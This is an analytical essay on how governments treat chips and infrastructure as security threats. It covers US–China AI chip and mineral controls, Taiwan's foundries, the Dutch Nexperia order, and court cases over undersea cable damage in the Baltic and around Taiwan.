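Chinese officials had been describing AI as a security matter before the American controls began. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government did so to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology helped this effort, as did the Communist Party's concern for its hold on power. In this account, the government could in principle simply instruct most of the people it was trying to persuade, but it still needed their effort and money. Zeng warned that an inward-looking policy could damage the Chinese AI industry it was meant to strengthen.

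*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's success alarmed Beijing because China seemed to be losing the AI race and the chatbot's answers might weaken official ideology. The Chinese government regulated generative AI at home while promoting its own versions. DeepSeek's success then caused similar anxiety in Washington. Zeng describes this as a security dilemma, in which each side's effort to protect itself looks threatening to the other.

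In May 2023, China's internet regulator told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from the American company Micron, citing security risks. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip, the same regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained "backdoors", hidden means of tracking it or switching it off. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied the claim. But American lawmakers had proposed such tracking to prevent smuggling, which gave Chinese officials a reason to distrust the chip.

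In November 2025, press reports based on unnamed sources described Chinese guidance that required data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. In August 2026 China began to let in some H200s case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. This limit does little about backdoors, since a Chinese company that used the chips abroad could still expose its data. It would help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by reserving much of the home market for them. Industrial policy therefore explains the import limits better than fear of backdoors does, though both motives could be present.

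China's controls on minerals follow American measures more directly. In December 2024, soon after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. It restricted seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, and expanded those restrictions in October. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in South Korea later that month, after which China suspended many of the measures for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban by only two months, to 27 January 2027.

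Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told the state newspaper Global Times that the controls safeguard national security and help prevent international instability (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Beijing, like Washington, has used its controls to bargain, but it kept in force the part of the 2024 notice that bans exports to the American military. It has thus drawn a clearer line between what it will and won't bargain away than the American government did when it licensed 150,000 chips to a company on the Pentagon's list.

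### Whether Taiwan's foundries protect it

In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison argued that Taiwan's chip industry acts as a "silicon shield" against China, a phrase President Tsai Ing-wen later adopted. In this argument, China would damage its own economy by attacking, because its factories need Taiwanese chips, and other countries, above all the United States, would have strong reasons to defend the island. Taiwanese leaders who use the argument aim it more at foreign governments than at their own voters.

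American policy has weakened the argument that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from a Chinese attack. The fewer advanced chips China can legally buy from TSMC, the less it would lose if the factories stopped. New factories elsewhere will also reduce other countries' dependence on Taiwan. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that the United States make half of the chips it uses. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her government would not agree to such a split.

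Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, and a government that thinks its sovereignty is at stake may accept a very large economic loss. Some people worry that Taiwan's chip factories might be a reason to invade. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could run them after taking them by force, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. In 2021 the academics Jared McKinney and Peter Harris had proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories itself, so that China would gain nothing. Taiwan's intelligence chief rejected the idea as unnecessary, for much the same reason Liu gave.

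China has not invaded Taiwan since TSMC became indispensable, but it did not invade in the decades before either, so the historical record is weak evidence on whether TSMC's factories deter it. The factories make a war more damaging for everyone. They would deter China only if its leaders cared more about avoiding that damage than about controlling the island, and outsiders cannot know how they would choose.

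### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other basic components. IO+'s *Dutch cabinet seizes Nexperia over technological security fears* (2025) puts its output at over 110 billion products a year and its revenue at $2.06 billion, so the average product sells for about two cents. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech owns Nexperia, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive.

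On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economic affairs minister, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that lets ministers order owners to keep goods available for an emergency. No minister had used it before. The government announced the order 12 days later, saying that "serious governance shortcomings" at the company threatened crucial technological knowledge on Dutch and European soil (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Karremans told parliament that he had serious indications of improper transfers of production capacity, money and intellectual property to a Chinese company owned by Zhang Xuezheng, then Nexperia's chief executive.

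The order froze Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staffing for a year, and Karremans said he could block or reverse company decisions. Wingtech still owned the shares and ordinary production continued, so press reports that he had "seized" Nexperia were overstated. Taylor Wessing says the act sets out few criteria for using such powers, which seems to leave the minister wide discretion.

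American export controls were part of the background to the Dutch order. Wingtech had been on a US trade blacklist since December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on the list. Nexperia had promised the Dutch government to change its governance to avoid the restrictions but had not done so. Court papers later showed that American officials had told Dutch diplomats in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to win an exemption. A court also found grounds for the concerns about Zhang, so the American officials' statement does not show that those concerns were a pretext.

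On 1 October, after a closed hearing, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang at the request of Nexperia's executives. It later put all but one of Nexperia's shares under a trustee. According to Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025), the judges saw "well founded reasons to doubt" how Zhang was running the company. One reason was that Nexperia had placed very large orders with a struggling Chinese sister company in which Zhang had a stake. The government said it had no part in the court's decision.

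On 4 October, according to Nexperia, China's commerce ministry barred the company's Chinese operations from exporting. The ban became public ten days later. It had a large effect because Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70% of the resulting chips to China for packaging. Carmakers use hundreds of these chips in each vehicle and had only a few weeks of stock. The Dutch order, which was meant to keep chips available, had helped to cause a shortage. Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut output elsewhere in North America, the German supplier Bosch reduced working hours at one factory, and European carmakers warned of stoppages.

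Trump and Xi settled the immediate problem at their meeting in South Korea. China agreed to let exports resume, and the United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, 50 days into its planned one-year term. He called China's steps a "show of goodwill" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

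### The dispute in the courts

Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia when the Dutch government suspended its order, because the court's measures remained in force. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in China for 8 billion yuan, alleging that they had carried out discriminatory Dutch restrictions. In August a court in Dongguan froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in its main Chinese businesses, until August 2029. The case had not yet gone to trial, according to Reuters' *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026).

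By then Nexperia had split in practice. *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the Chinese units had stopped following instructions from Nijmegen in October 2025 and were now approving Chinese wafer suppliers. In November 2026 Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) describes its claim that they had built a competing supply chain in China, which Wingtech rejects. The Dutch order may have hastened this separation or interrupted one that Zhang had already begun.

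Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that the court-appointed managers have proposed splitting the company, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese business and outside investors controlling the rest. Wingtech calls this expropriation. The Dongguan freeze would block such a deal until 2029 unless the court lifted it. On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

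### The five questions

| | American chip controls | Dutch order over Nexperia |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim | BIS and the president's advisers | One minister |
| What was to be protected, and from what | The American military and technological lead, from China | European supply and know-how, from the company's chief executive |
| Who had to accept it | Allied governments, and companies that had to comply | Nobody in advance |
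| What measures followed | Licences and refusals, later with payments | A freeze under a 1952 emergency law |
| What else changed | Chinese controls on minerals and foreign chips | A divided company and lawsuits in two countries |

The Dutch order is the clearest extraordinary measure so far, but it came with hardly any securitising speech. Karremans kept it quiet for 12 days, then presented it as a response to bad management and said it was not aimed at any country. American officials talked far more openly about a Chinese threat but acted through routine export licensing. If the Copenhagen School were right that dramatic claims prepare the way for exceptional steps, one would expect the Americans to have taken the extraordinary measure and the Dutch the routine one.

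The Dutch order took effect before any audience had judged it. The most important response came from Beijing, which didn't need to be persuaded of anything and could stop the chip supply because the packaging plants are in China. Strategic geography easily explains how an opponent can ignore the argument and cut off the supply, while securitisation theory explains little about it.

It is hard to tell whether the emergency power was necessary. One day after Karremans used it, the court suspended Zhang under ordinary company law. But Karremans could not have known how the court would rule. The court's task was to protect the company, and a judge might not have weighed the minister's wider concerns, such as keeping production in Europe.

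### Chips in European security policy

European leaders began to treat chips as a strategic matter when shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic stopped car factories. In 2021 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that "there is no digital without chips". The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aims to double Europe's share of world production to 20% by 2030, but the Commission forecasts 11.7%. If a crisis is declared, the act lets the Commission demand information from chipmakers and make subsidised factories put critical orders first. The Commission did not use these powers in the Nexperia dispute.

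More wafer factories would probably have helped little, because Europe was short of packaging. Much of the public debate on the Chips Act had concerned advanced production, but in 2025 carmakers ran short of two-cent parts. A related law on critical raw materials sets a target of processing 40% of the EU's annual consumption of strategic materials within the bloc. Meeting it would reduce the EU's exposure to Chinese mineral controls, but the EU has no equivalent target for packaging.

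The Dutch government wants a second Chips Act. It is also expected to widen its investment screening law, which lets ministers examine foreign purchases of sensitive companies, to cover six more kinds of technology, including some AI. Screening would let a minister object before a sale, without emergency powers. Wingtech took over Nexperia in 2019, before the screening law existed.

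## Cable breaks in the Baltic Sea and Europe's response

When cables began to break in the Baltic Sea in 2023, governments in the region could usually identify the ship from its position signals, but they could not tell whether anyone on board, or in Moscow, had meant to do damage. Ministers spoke of sabotage, and NATO began to patrol the cables in January 2025. By late 2026 a Finnish court had jailed two seafarers for deliberate damage, while officials in several countries had become more confident that the breaks were accidents.

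### From obscurity to alarm

Few scholars had treated cables as a political subject before this. Liebetrau and Bueger (2021), in *Protecting hidden infrastructure*, made the first systematic survey of the academic work and found that most writers saw cables as a target for terrorists and hybrid warfare (hostile acts short of open war), or as a technical or regulatory problem. In a commentary that year, *Beyond Triple Invisibility*, they argued that cables are neglected because they are out of sight, because people pay little attention to the sea, and because people notice infrastructure only when it fails.

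Bueger and Liebetrau's commentary also saw a substantial risk of "threat inflation and fearmongering". Russian submarine activity near cable routes had worried Western governments since it became public in 2015, but as of 2021 nobody had publicly reported a hostile attack on the modern cable network. Warnings of such attacks were based on a general reading of world politics.

In September 2022 explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which had been built to carry Russian gas to Germany. The attack put the seabed on Europe's security agenda. The European Commission drew up an action plan, NATO set up a coordination cell, and Germany and Norway sent out patrols. Many people in the West suspected Russia at first, but German prosecutors have since indicted a Ukrainian who was a special forces officer at the time. Ukraine denies any role. The attack is therefore poor evidence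 of Russian sabotage, but European governments kept adding to the measures it had prompted.

Bueger and Liebetrau (2023) explained in *Critical maritime infrastructure protection* why those measures were likely to fall short. A cable may cross several legal zones, and the ships above it are mainly under the jurisdiction of the countries whose flags they fly. Ship-tracking systems cover the surface, but the threat may come from below it. Nobody can watch the whole length of every cable. A hostile state can also pass off an attack as an accident, so governments may have to respond before they know what has happened.

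### Four ships in 27 months

| Date | Ship and flag | What it damaged | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | *Newnew Polar Bear*, Hong Kong | Balticconnector gas pipeline (Finland–Estonia), and telecoms cables from Estonia to Finland and Sweden | Pipeline about six months, cables a matter of weeks |
| November 2024 | *Yi Peng 3*, China | Telecoms cables from Lithuania to Sweden and from Finland to Germany (C-Lion1) | About ten days |
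| December 2024 | *Eagle S*, Cook Islands | Estlink 2 power cable (Finland–Estonia) and four telecoms cables | Power cable about six months, telecoms cables a matter of weeks |
| December 2025 | *Fitburg*, St Vincent and the Grenadines | Two telecoms cables between Finland and Estonia | Unclear |

In each case investigators suspected a dragged anchor. The telecoms breaks did little harm to the public because operators rerouted the traffic. Losing Estlink 2 mattered more because it cut the power capacity between Finland and Estonia from 1,016 to 358 megawatts, six weeks before the Baltic states were due to disconnect from the Russian-run electricity grid. The cable's owners are claiming about €105 million from three officers of the *Eagle S*, of which €55.3 million is for repairs and most of the rest for lost income.

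The *Yi Peng 3* case showed how little the coastal states could do. The Chinese bulk carrier stopped in international waters in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, and stayed there for about a month while naval and coastguard vessels watched it. Chinese officials then inspected the ship, with observers from Sweden, Denmark, Germany and Finland on board, and it sailed away. In April 2025 Swedish accident investigators reported that they could not establish whether the crew had dropped the anchor on purpose.

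### What a coastal state may do to a foreign ship

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a coastal state has full jurisdiction within its territorial sea, which may extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. In its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which may extend from there to 200 nautical miles, the state controls fishing and other economic uses, but foreign ships keep most of the freedoms they have on the high seas. Finland and Estonia have claimed less than 12 miles in parts of the Gulf of Finland, which leaves an international corridor to St Petersburg. Ships bound to and from Russia's Baltic ports can therefore drag an anchor across the cables in the gulf without entering any state's territorial sea.

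Article 113 of UNCLOS requires every state to make it an offence for its own ships, or people under its jurisdiction, to break a cable wilfully or through culpable negligence. Most states have not passed the required laws, according to Bueger and Liebetrau's 2021 commentary. Article 113 also does not clearly give a coastal state authority over foreign ships. An article from TalTech, the technical university in Tallinn, suggested that Finland and Estonia could invoke it if they proved intent or negligence, but this seems unlikely to work against a tanker registered in the Cook Islands.

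The 1884 convention on submarine telegraph cables has a provision on boarding ships. The Lieber Institute's *The Baltic Sea Cable-Cuts and Ship Interdiction* explains that even if Denmark or Sweden had used it against the *Yi Peng 3*, the boarding party could only have checked the ship's papers and questioned the crew. The provision's legal status is also unclear, and states have hardly ever used it.

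Finnish authorities got round this problem with the *Eagle S* by urging its crew to enter Finnish territorial waters, where armed units boarded the tanker by helicopter. The crew did not resist. This method works only if the captain cooperates, and a captain who knows the law can refuse.

### The *Eagle S* in the Finnish courts

Prosecutors charged the tanker's captain and two other officers in August 2025 and asked for at least two and a half years in prison. Lloyd's List, the shipping newspaper, stressed that prosecutors did not accuse the men of cutting the cables deliberately. The case was about negligence in maintaining the windlass, the winch that holds and raises the anchor. The defence said a fault in the winch had let the anchor fall unnoticed.

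On 3 October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the men were guilty. It found that the anchor's securing mechanism had failed, and so treated the break as an "incident of navigation". Article 97 of UNCLOS allows only the ship's flag state or the defendants' home countries, in this case the Cook Islands, Georgia and India, to bring criminal proceedings over such incidents. Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law at Åbo Akademi University, said this left ships free to break cables if their flag state did not care.

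On 27 August 2026, the Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the ruling. According to *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the judges first agreed with the lower court that the offence had taken effect in Finland, so Finnish criminal law could treat it as committed there. They then asked whether UNCLOS prevented Finland from applying that law. Article 92 gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over its ships on the high seas, but according to a summary in the CML CMI Database of maritime case law, the court held that the article does not settle whose criminal law applies when the consequences occur in another state.

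Article 97 was the harder obstacle. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the court divided the voyage in two. The anchor's first fall could count as an accident, which Finland could not prosecute. But at 3:20 p.m. on 25 December, after the first cable had broken, Finnish authorities contacted the ship, and the crew falsely told them that both anchors were raised and secured. The tanker then dragged its anchor for more than three hours and cut four more cables. The court held that this was no longer an accident under the convention.

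If the ruling stands, Finland can prosecute a crew that answers a radio call falsely and sails on, but still not one that honestly fails to notice its anchor on the seabed. Watching ships and calling them quickly therefore helps prosecutors even when nobody can legally board.

The trial itself may never happen. The three men have left Finland, and the case has not returned to the District Court in practice because they and the shipping company have asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal. LB.ua's *операція проти судна Eagle S обійшлася Фінляндії майже в 14 млн євро* (2026), which relies on the Finnish broadcaster Yle, reported in late October that the request was pending. It also put the extra cost of the police operation at about €1.4 million, mostly for Christmas overtime. (The 14 million in its headline is a slip.)

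### The *Fitburg* convictions

The appeal ruling came before a second trial, which concerned the cargo ship *Fitburg*. The ship left St Petersburg for Haifa in Israel on 30 December 2025 and dragged its anchor gear along the seabed for about 130 kilometres. The gear crossed nine telecoms and power cables and a gas pipeline. Two of the telecoms cables were damaged.

On 5 November 2026 the District Court sentenced the Russian captain, Andrei Maksimenko, to three and a half years in prison and the Azerbaijani boatswain, Vusal Majidov, to two years and ten months. It also ordered them to pay about €2 million. Blueconomy's *Finlandia, prima condanna per sabotaggio di cavi sottomarini* calls it the first judgment of its kind in Finland. The captain's lawyers have said they will appeal.

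Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage* reports that the crew had secured the anchor in port, that its locking mechanism worked, and that somebody lowered it before the ship left Russian waters. The drag marks ran towards the Russian maritime boundary. The judges found that both men knew the anchor was down and let the ship continue, and that Majidov helped keep it going for about two hours after Finnish authorities first called. The defence blamed a technical fault.

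The court did not decide who lowered the anchor, and prosecutors had not claimed that either man did. The convictions rest on what the two men knew and allowed. Nobody proved a motive, and a crew may keep sailing because a foreign government told it to, or because stopping would bring an arrest, a delay and a bill. The verdict is better evidence of deliberate damage than anything in the earlier cases, but it is not evidence that the Russian state ordered the damage.

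### Accident or sabotage

Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, said the day after C-Lion1 broke that nobody believed the damage was accidental. Other ministers and EU officials spoke of hybrid attacks after the *Eagle S* incident. The ship belonged to Russia's "shadow fleet" of up to 1,000 ageing ships with obscure owners, which carry sanctioned Russian goods, mainly oil. The ministers and officials pointed to a pattern of several breaks in one sea within a short time, during a war in which Russia had a reason to punish Ukraine's supporters.

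In January 2025 The Washington Post reported an emerging view among American and European security services that inexperienced crews and badly maintained ships had caused the breaks. That month another ship, the *Vezhen*, damaged a cable between Latvia and Sweden, and a Swedish prosecutor concluded within days that bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship were to blame. An October 2025 post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, *The difficulty of bringing criminal cases for submarine cable damage* (2025), also described negligence as more likely than sabotage in the *Eagle S* case. By August 2026 officials from several countries on the North and Baltic seas were telling the news site Martin writes for that their governments increasingly thought the Kremlin had not directed the incidents.

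Base rates support the cautious view. The industry usually estimates that fishing and anchors cause 70% to 80% of the 150 to 200 cable faults worldwide each year. Bueger and Liebetrau's 2021 commentary gives a lower figure, at least 40%, for fishing, shipping and other marine activity. Malcolm and Chapsos find that natural hazards and accidents cause most of the damage to British seabed infrastructure. The maritime data company Windward counts at least 11 cables damaged or cut in the Baltic from October 2023 to the end of 2025, which is about five a year, or some 3% of the world total. That is not obviously more than one would expect in a shallow, crowded sea.

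The comparison is rough because Windward's count includes a power cable, while the worldwide count covers telecoms cables. The Baltic's own record before 2023 would be a better baseline. The breaks are also not independent, since the *Eagle S* alone accounts for five of them. Officials found the number of broken cables less strange than the behaviour of ships that dragged anchors for hours, which should slow a ship enough for its crew to notice.

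A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such oddities should change an opinion. Suppose that one anchor-dragging incident in 20 is sabotage, and that a saboteur's crew is three times as likely as a careless one to sail on after a warning. If a crew sails on, the probability of sabotage rises from 5% to about 14%. An anchor lowered in Russian waters with a working lock might be 20 times as likely under sabotage, which alone would raise the probability from 5% to about 50%. Someone who is more suspicious of Russia to begin with will end with higher figures. The route from a Russian port should count for little, because old, badly kept ships are common on it, so it makes an accident more likely as well as an attack.

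Pekka Toveri, a former head of Finnish military intelligence, rejected the accident theory in The Washington Post's report, arguing that deniability is the whole point of a hybrid operation. He is right that a competent saboteur would choose a method that looks like carelessness, but the same argument would apply to any accident. If signs of intent suggest sabotage and their absence suggests skilful sabotage, no investigation could count against the claim.

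Other evidence points to Russian preparation for a war. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Russian deep-sea submersibles had trained that spring near Svalbard in the Arctic (MarineLink, *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise*, 2026). They belonged to GUGI, the defence ministry's directorate for deep-sea research, and were simulating the use of a secret device that could disable cables without leaving traces. British, Norwegian and American forces confronted the vessels, which left without finishing the exercise or damaging any cable. British and Norwegian officials also went to Moscow to say what they had seen, hoping to make Russia hesitate.

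The account depends on two anonymous Western officials who would not describe how the device works, although Britain and Norway had announced in April that they had uncovered a covert Russian operation in those waters. Russia's defence ministry did not comment, and the Kremlin denies conducting sabotage in NATO countries. If the report is accurate, it greatly strengthens the case for protecting cables, but it does not establish what happened in the Baltic. The officials said the exercise concerned a conflict with NATO. A state that could cut a cable without leaving a trace would also have less reason to use a freighter that leaves a furrow 130 kilometres long, unless it wanted people to see the damage and argue about it.

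Windward also tracks "drifting", in which ships sail slowly over or near cables and pipelines. In 2025 the number of drifting vessels rose by 52% in the North Sea, to 13,079, and fell by 5% in the Baltic, to 526. Security experts see extensive mapping of this infrastructure as preparation for sabotage, but many of the 13,079 ships must have had ordinary reasons for going slowly, such as waiting for a berth.

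### Patrols, repair ships and the European Union's plan

Leaders of the NATO countries around the Baltic met in Helsinki on 14 January 2025 and launched Baltic Sentry, a patrol by frigates, aircraft and naval drones. The British-led operation Nordic Warden, which also began that month, monitors shipping near cables. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, warned captains that threats to infrastructure could lead to boarding, impounding and arrest. The law of the sea did not clearly allow all of these measures outside territorial waters.

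Patrols can be useful even with limited powers. An aircraft or warship can find a vessel that has slowed for no apparent reason and ask it to check its anchor, which would help whether the crew is careless or hostile. The Court of Appeal noted that only intervention by the Finnish authorities had kept the *Eagle S* from cutting more cables. Baltic Sentry did not prevent the *Fitburg* breaks, though Finnish forces seized that ship quickly.

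The patrols also carry risks. In May 2025 the Estonian navy tried to stop the *Jaguar*, a tanker that Estonia said was sailing without a valid flag. Warships of any country may board a ship without nationality, because it has no flag state to protect it. Russia sent a fighter jet, which briefly entered Estonian airspace, and the tanker went on to Russian waters. Other captains in the shadow fleet could reasonably hope for similar help.

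The European Commission published its Action Plan on Cable Security in February 2025, with measures to prevent, detect and repair cable damage and deter further attacks. Its proposals include more surveillance shared between the countries around each sea, tests of how networks cope with losses, and a reserve fleet of European cable ships for emergencies. Some public money has also gone into detection. The National Maritime Foundation's *Elements of a ‘Legal Finish’ for the Protection of Critical Underwater Infrastructure* mentions a €25 million European Investment Bank loan facility for a Dutch company whose fibre-optic sensors help to identify underwater threats.

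Repair is the easiest of these measures to justify, whatever caused the breaks. A government that wants spare repair ships for a crisis will probably have to pay for them. Bueger and Liebetrau add that quick repair discourages attacks because an attacker gains less, which is known as deterrence by denial. Power cables probably deserve priority because they can take much longer to repair. In the Baltic, telecoms cables are repaired in days or weeks while their traffic is rerouted, but the Estlink 2 power cable took half a year.

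The remaining tool is to designate cables as critical infrastructure. *Achieving Depth*, a 2025 study by Camino Kavanagh and colleagues published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats cables this way and focuses on whether a country can absorb damage, restore service and adapt afterwards. By that standard, putting cables on a national list achieves little until someone has decided who will pay for the spare routes and ships.

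### Whose infrastructure is it?

The phrase "critical national infrastructure" fits the *Fitburg* case awkwardly because the case involved several countries. One of the damaged cables belongs to the Finnish company Elisa but lies in Estonia's economic zone (LB.ua, *Фінський суд увязнив російського капітана за пошкодження підводних кабелів у Балтійському морі*, 2026). The other belongs to Arelion, a Swedish-based carrier (Mediafax, *Un căpitan rus, condamnat la închisoare*). A Finnish court convicted the Russian captain and Azerbaijani boatswain, who were taking the Caribbean-registered ship to Israel.

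Bueger and Liebetrau argue in a 2023 article that most critical infrastructure policy is still national and land-based. A state can fence a power station on its own territory, but it cannot protect a cable alone, because the far end is in another country, the middle may be in a third country's maritime zone, and a break at any point stops the whole line. Protection therefore depends on relations between the connected states. National lists of critical infrastructure also depend on political judgement, because "vital" and "significant" have no technical definition. Each government decides what its society can't do without, so two countries may rank the same cable differently. Britain, for example, depends on a few transatlantic cables and so has priorities that Finland doesn't share.

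The national label can help a state prosecute, which this argument overlooks. Both Finnish rulings in favour of jurisdiction depend on harm inside Finland. If the judges had seen the cables only as parts of a shared international network, with no particular state as the victim, the case could have gone only to the flag state. This approach helps only a country that can show domestic harm and has custody of the crew, and it does not help when a cable breaks in mid-ocean. Several states might also claim jurisdiction over the same case. Robert Beckman, a specialist in the law of the sea cited in the Lieber Institute article, wants a new global treaty on the subject, but Bueger and Liebetrau saw little appetite for one in 2021.

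### Acting without knowing who did it

Defence ministers, heads of government and NATO officials were the main people who presented the Baltic cable breaks as a security threat. They described a Russian campaign of deniable attacks and called for the protection of cables and pipelines, and thereby of the electricity, communications and independence of small states next to Russia. The allies had to accept this claim before NATO would send ships. They did so within three weeks of the *Eagle S* breaks, although no government had proved who was responsible. Most of the measures that followed were patrols, funding and prosecutions, which ordinary politics allows. The most exceptional measure was the armed boarding of foreign merchant ships.

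After the cyber attacks on Estonia in 2007, the lack of proof against Russia helped to rule out collective defence. NATO could act over the cables without such proof because its leaders asked for less than collective defence. It can patrol the Baltic without knowing who damaged a cable. Convicting two sailors requires proof of what they did, while sanctions on a state or the use of Article 5 would require proof of a government's involvement. Nobody has asked the allies to invoke Article 5 over a Baltic cable. Securitisation can therefore succeed while attribution is uncertain, provided that the speakers choose measures that don't depend on attribution.

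It is harder to say whether the patrols were justified. Unnecessary patrols waste some fuel and sailors' time, while failing to stop real sabotage could leave a country short of power in winter. The Svalbard report strengthens the case for patrolling. But a military response to what may be a maintenance problem can draw attention away from routine remedies such as inspecting anchors in port, pressing flag states to enforce standards and making insurers ask questions. It also shows Russia that a broken anchor winch can occupy NATO's navies, which would be useful to anyone planning a real attack.

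Governments could defend the precaution more easily if they said in advance what would lead them to relax it. The allies announced Baltic Sentry at a moment of alarm, and the public has since heard mostly from anonymous officials that accidents increasingly seem to explain the breaks. If governments keep warning publicly of sabotage while officials privately blame bad seamanship, people who accepted the sabotage claim in January 2025 may not know that the evidence has changed.

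## Cable cuts around Taiwan

Taiwan had cables broken, with no motive proven, eight months before the first Baltic case. As an island, it has no land route for its data, and the strait between it and China is shallow and crowded with fishing boats and cargo ships. At the end of 2025 Taiwan had 15 international cables and 10 domestic ones serving its outlying islands, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *114年度臺灣海底通訊電纜損害原因分析及策進報告* (2026). The cabinet lists all 25 as critical infrastructure. Satellites are a poor substitute. Chunghwa Telecom, which owns the domestic cables, told the Control Yuan, a state body that investigates the government's conduct, that cables offer about a million times the bandwidth of satellites.

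### The Matsu outage

Matsu is a group of small Taiwanese islands close to the Chinese coast. In February 2023 Chinese vessels damaged both of its main cables to Taiwan within a week. *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* (Tong, 2026), a briefing for the Finnish foundation Centrum Balticum, describes how residents struggled to book medical appointments and businesses lost online orders and hotel reservations. Some people bought Chinese SIM cards to pick up a signal from the Chinese coast. A microwave link, which sends data by radio between masts, provided a limited service that fell well short of what households and shops needed.

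The islands then had to wait their turn for a repair ship, which Chunghwa Telecom at first did not expect before late April. A ship arrived sooner and restored service at the end of March, about 50 days after the second break.

Govella (2025), in *Undersea Cables, Geoeconomics, and Security in the Indo-Pacific*, notes that some observers believed the Chinese government had orchestrated this "invisible blockade", but that nobody could find evidence that it had. The outage still gave Taiwanese officials a recent case in which losing cables had plainly disrupted a community's daily life, which people who warn about cables usually lack.

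### Two ships in early 2025

At 7:45 a.m. on 3 January 2025, Chunghwa Telecom detected a fault in the Trans-Pacific Express, a cable that links Taiwan with the United States, Japan and South Korea. Position signals and coast guard radar showed that the *Shunxin 39*, a cargo ship with a Cameroonian flag and a Chinese crew, was the only vessel passing the break at the time. But the ship did not enter a Taiwanese port, and the coast guard could not board it immediately without Cameroon's help, so investigators had to rely mainly on the ship's track.

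The published version of the Control Yuan's report redacts the exact position of the break. The ministry puts it within 24 nautical miles of the coast, so it may or may not have been inside the 12-mile territorial sea, where Taiwan's jurisdiction would be clear. The ministry sent its evidence to prosecutors, who still had the case in February 2026.

Three days after the break, officials agreed on a new procedure, which they needed seven weeks later. The coast guard would bring suspect ships into port and call in a prosecutor as soon as it had evidence, while the port authorities arranged pilots, tugs and berths.

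On the night of 22 February the *Hong Tai 58*, a decrepit Togolese-flagged freighter with eight Chinese crew, lowered its anchor and about 160 metres of chain in a no-anchoring zone five nautical miles off Tainan, in south-western Taiwan. The anchor did not hold, and the ship zigzagged over the cable to the Penghu islands for more than two days. According to the Tainan District Court's judgment, a coast guard boat arrived at about 2:30 a.m. on 25 February and told the crew to raise the anchor and leave. The cable went dead at 3:03, five minutes before the anchor was fully up. The coast guard then stopped the ship and took it to port. Penghu stayed online because Chunghwa Telecom had a backup cable.

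The judges concluded that the cable broke as the crew raised the anchor. A patrol that orders a ship anchored over a cable to leave may therefore cause the cable to break.

### Why the court convicted the captain

Taiwan had jurisdiction because the *Hong Tai 58* was five miles offshore, well inside its territorial sea. The evidence was also unusually good. Coast guard officers had filmed the ship with its anchor down, and its electronic chart showed the cable as a red line labelled as an undersea optical cable. Chunghwa Telecom's tracking system found no other vessel within a kilometre of the break. Prosecutors had to wait for the repair ship to get pictures of the damage, because the fire service feared losing its underwater drone to the current, a research institute's help would have cost too much, and the navy worried about its divers' safety.

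The captain, Wang Yuliang, blamed rough weather and admitted only negligence. He said he had nothing to gain from breaking the cable, and that a saboteur would have switched off his position signal and left before the coast guard came. The judges replied that he might have kept the signal on so the ship's owner could check on him, and that the cable had not yet failed when the coast guard arrived. On 12 June 2025 they sentenced him to three years in prison.

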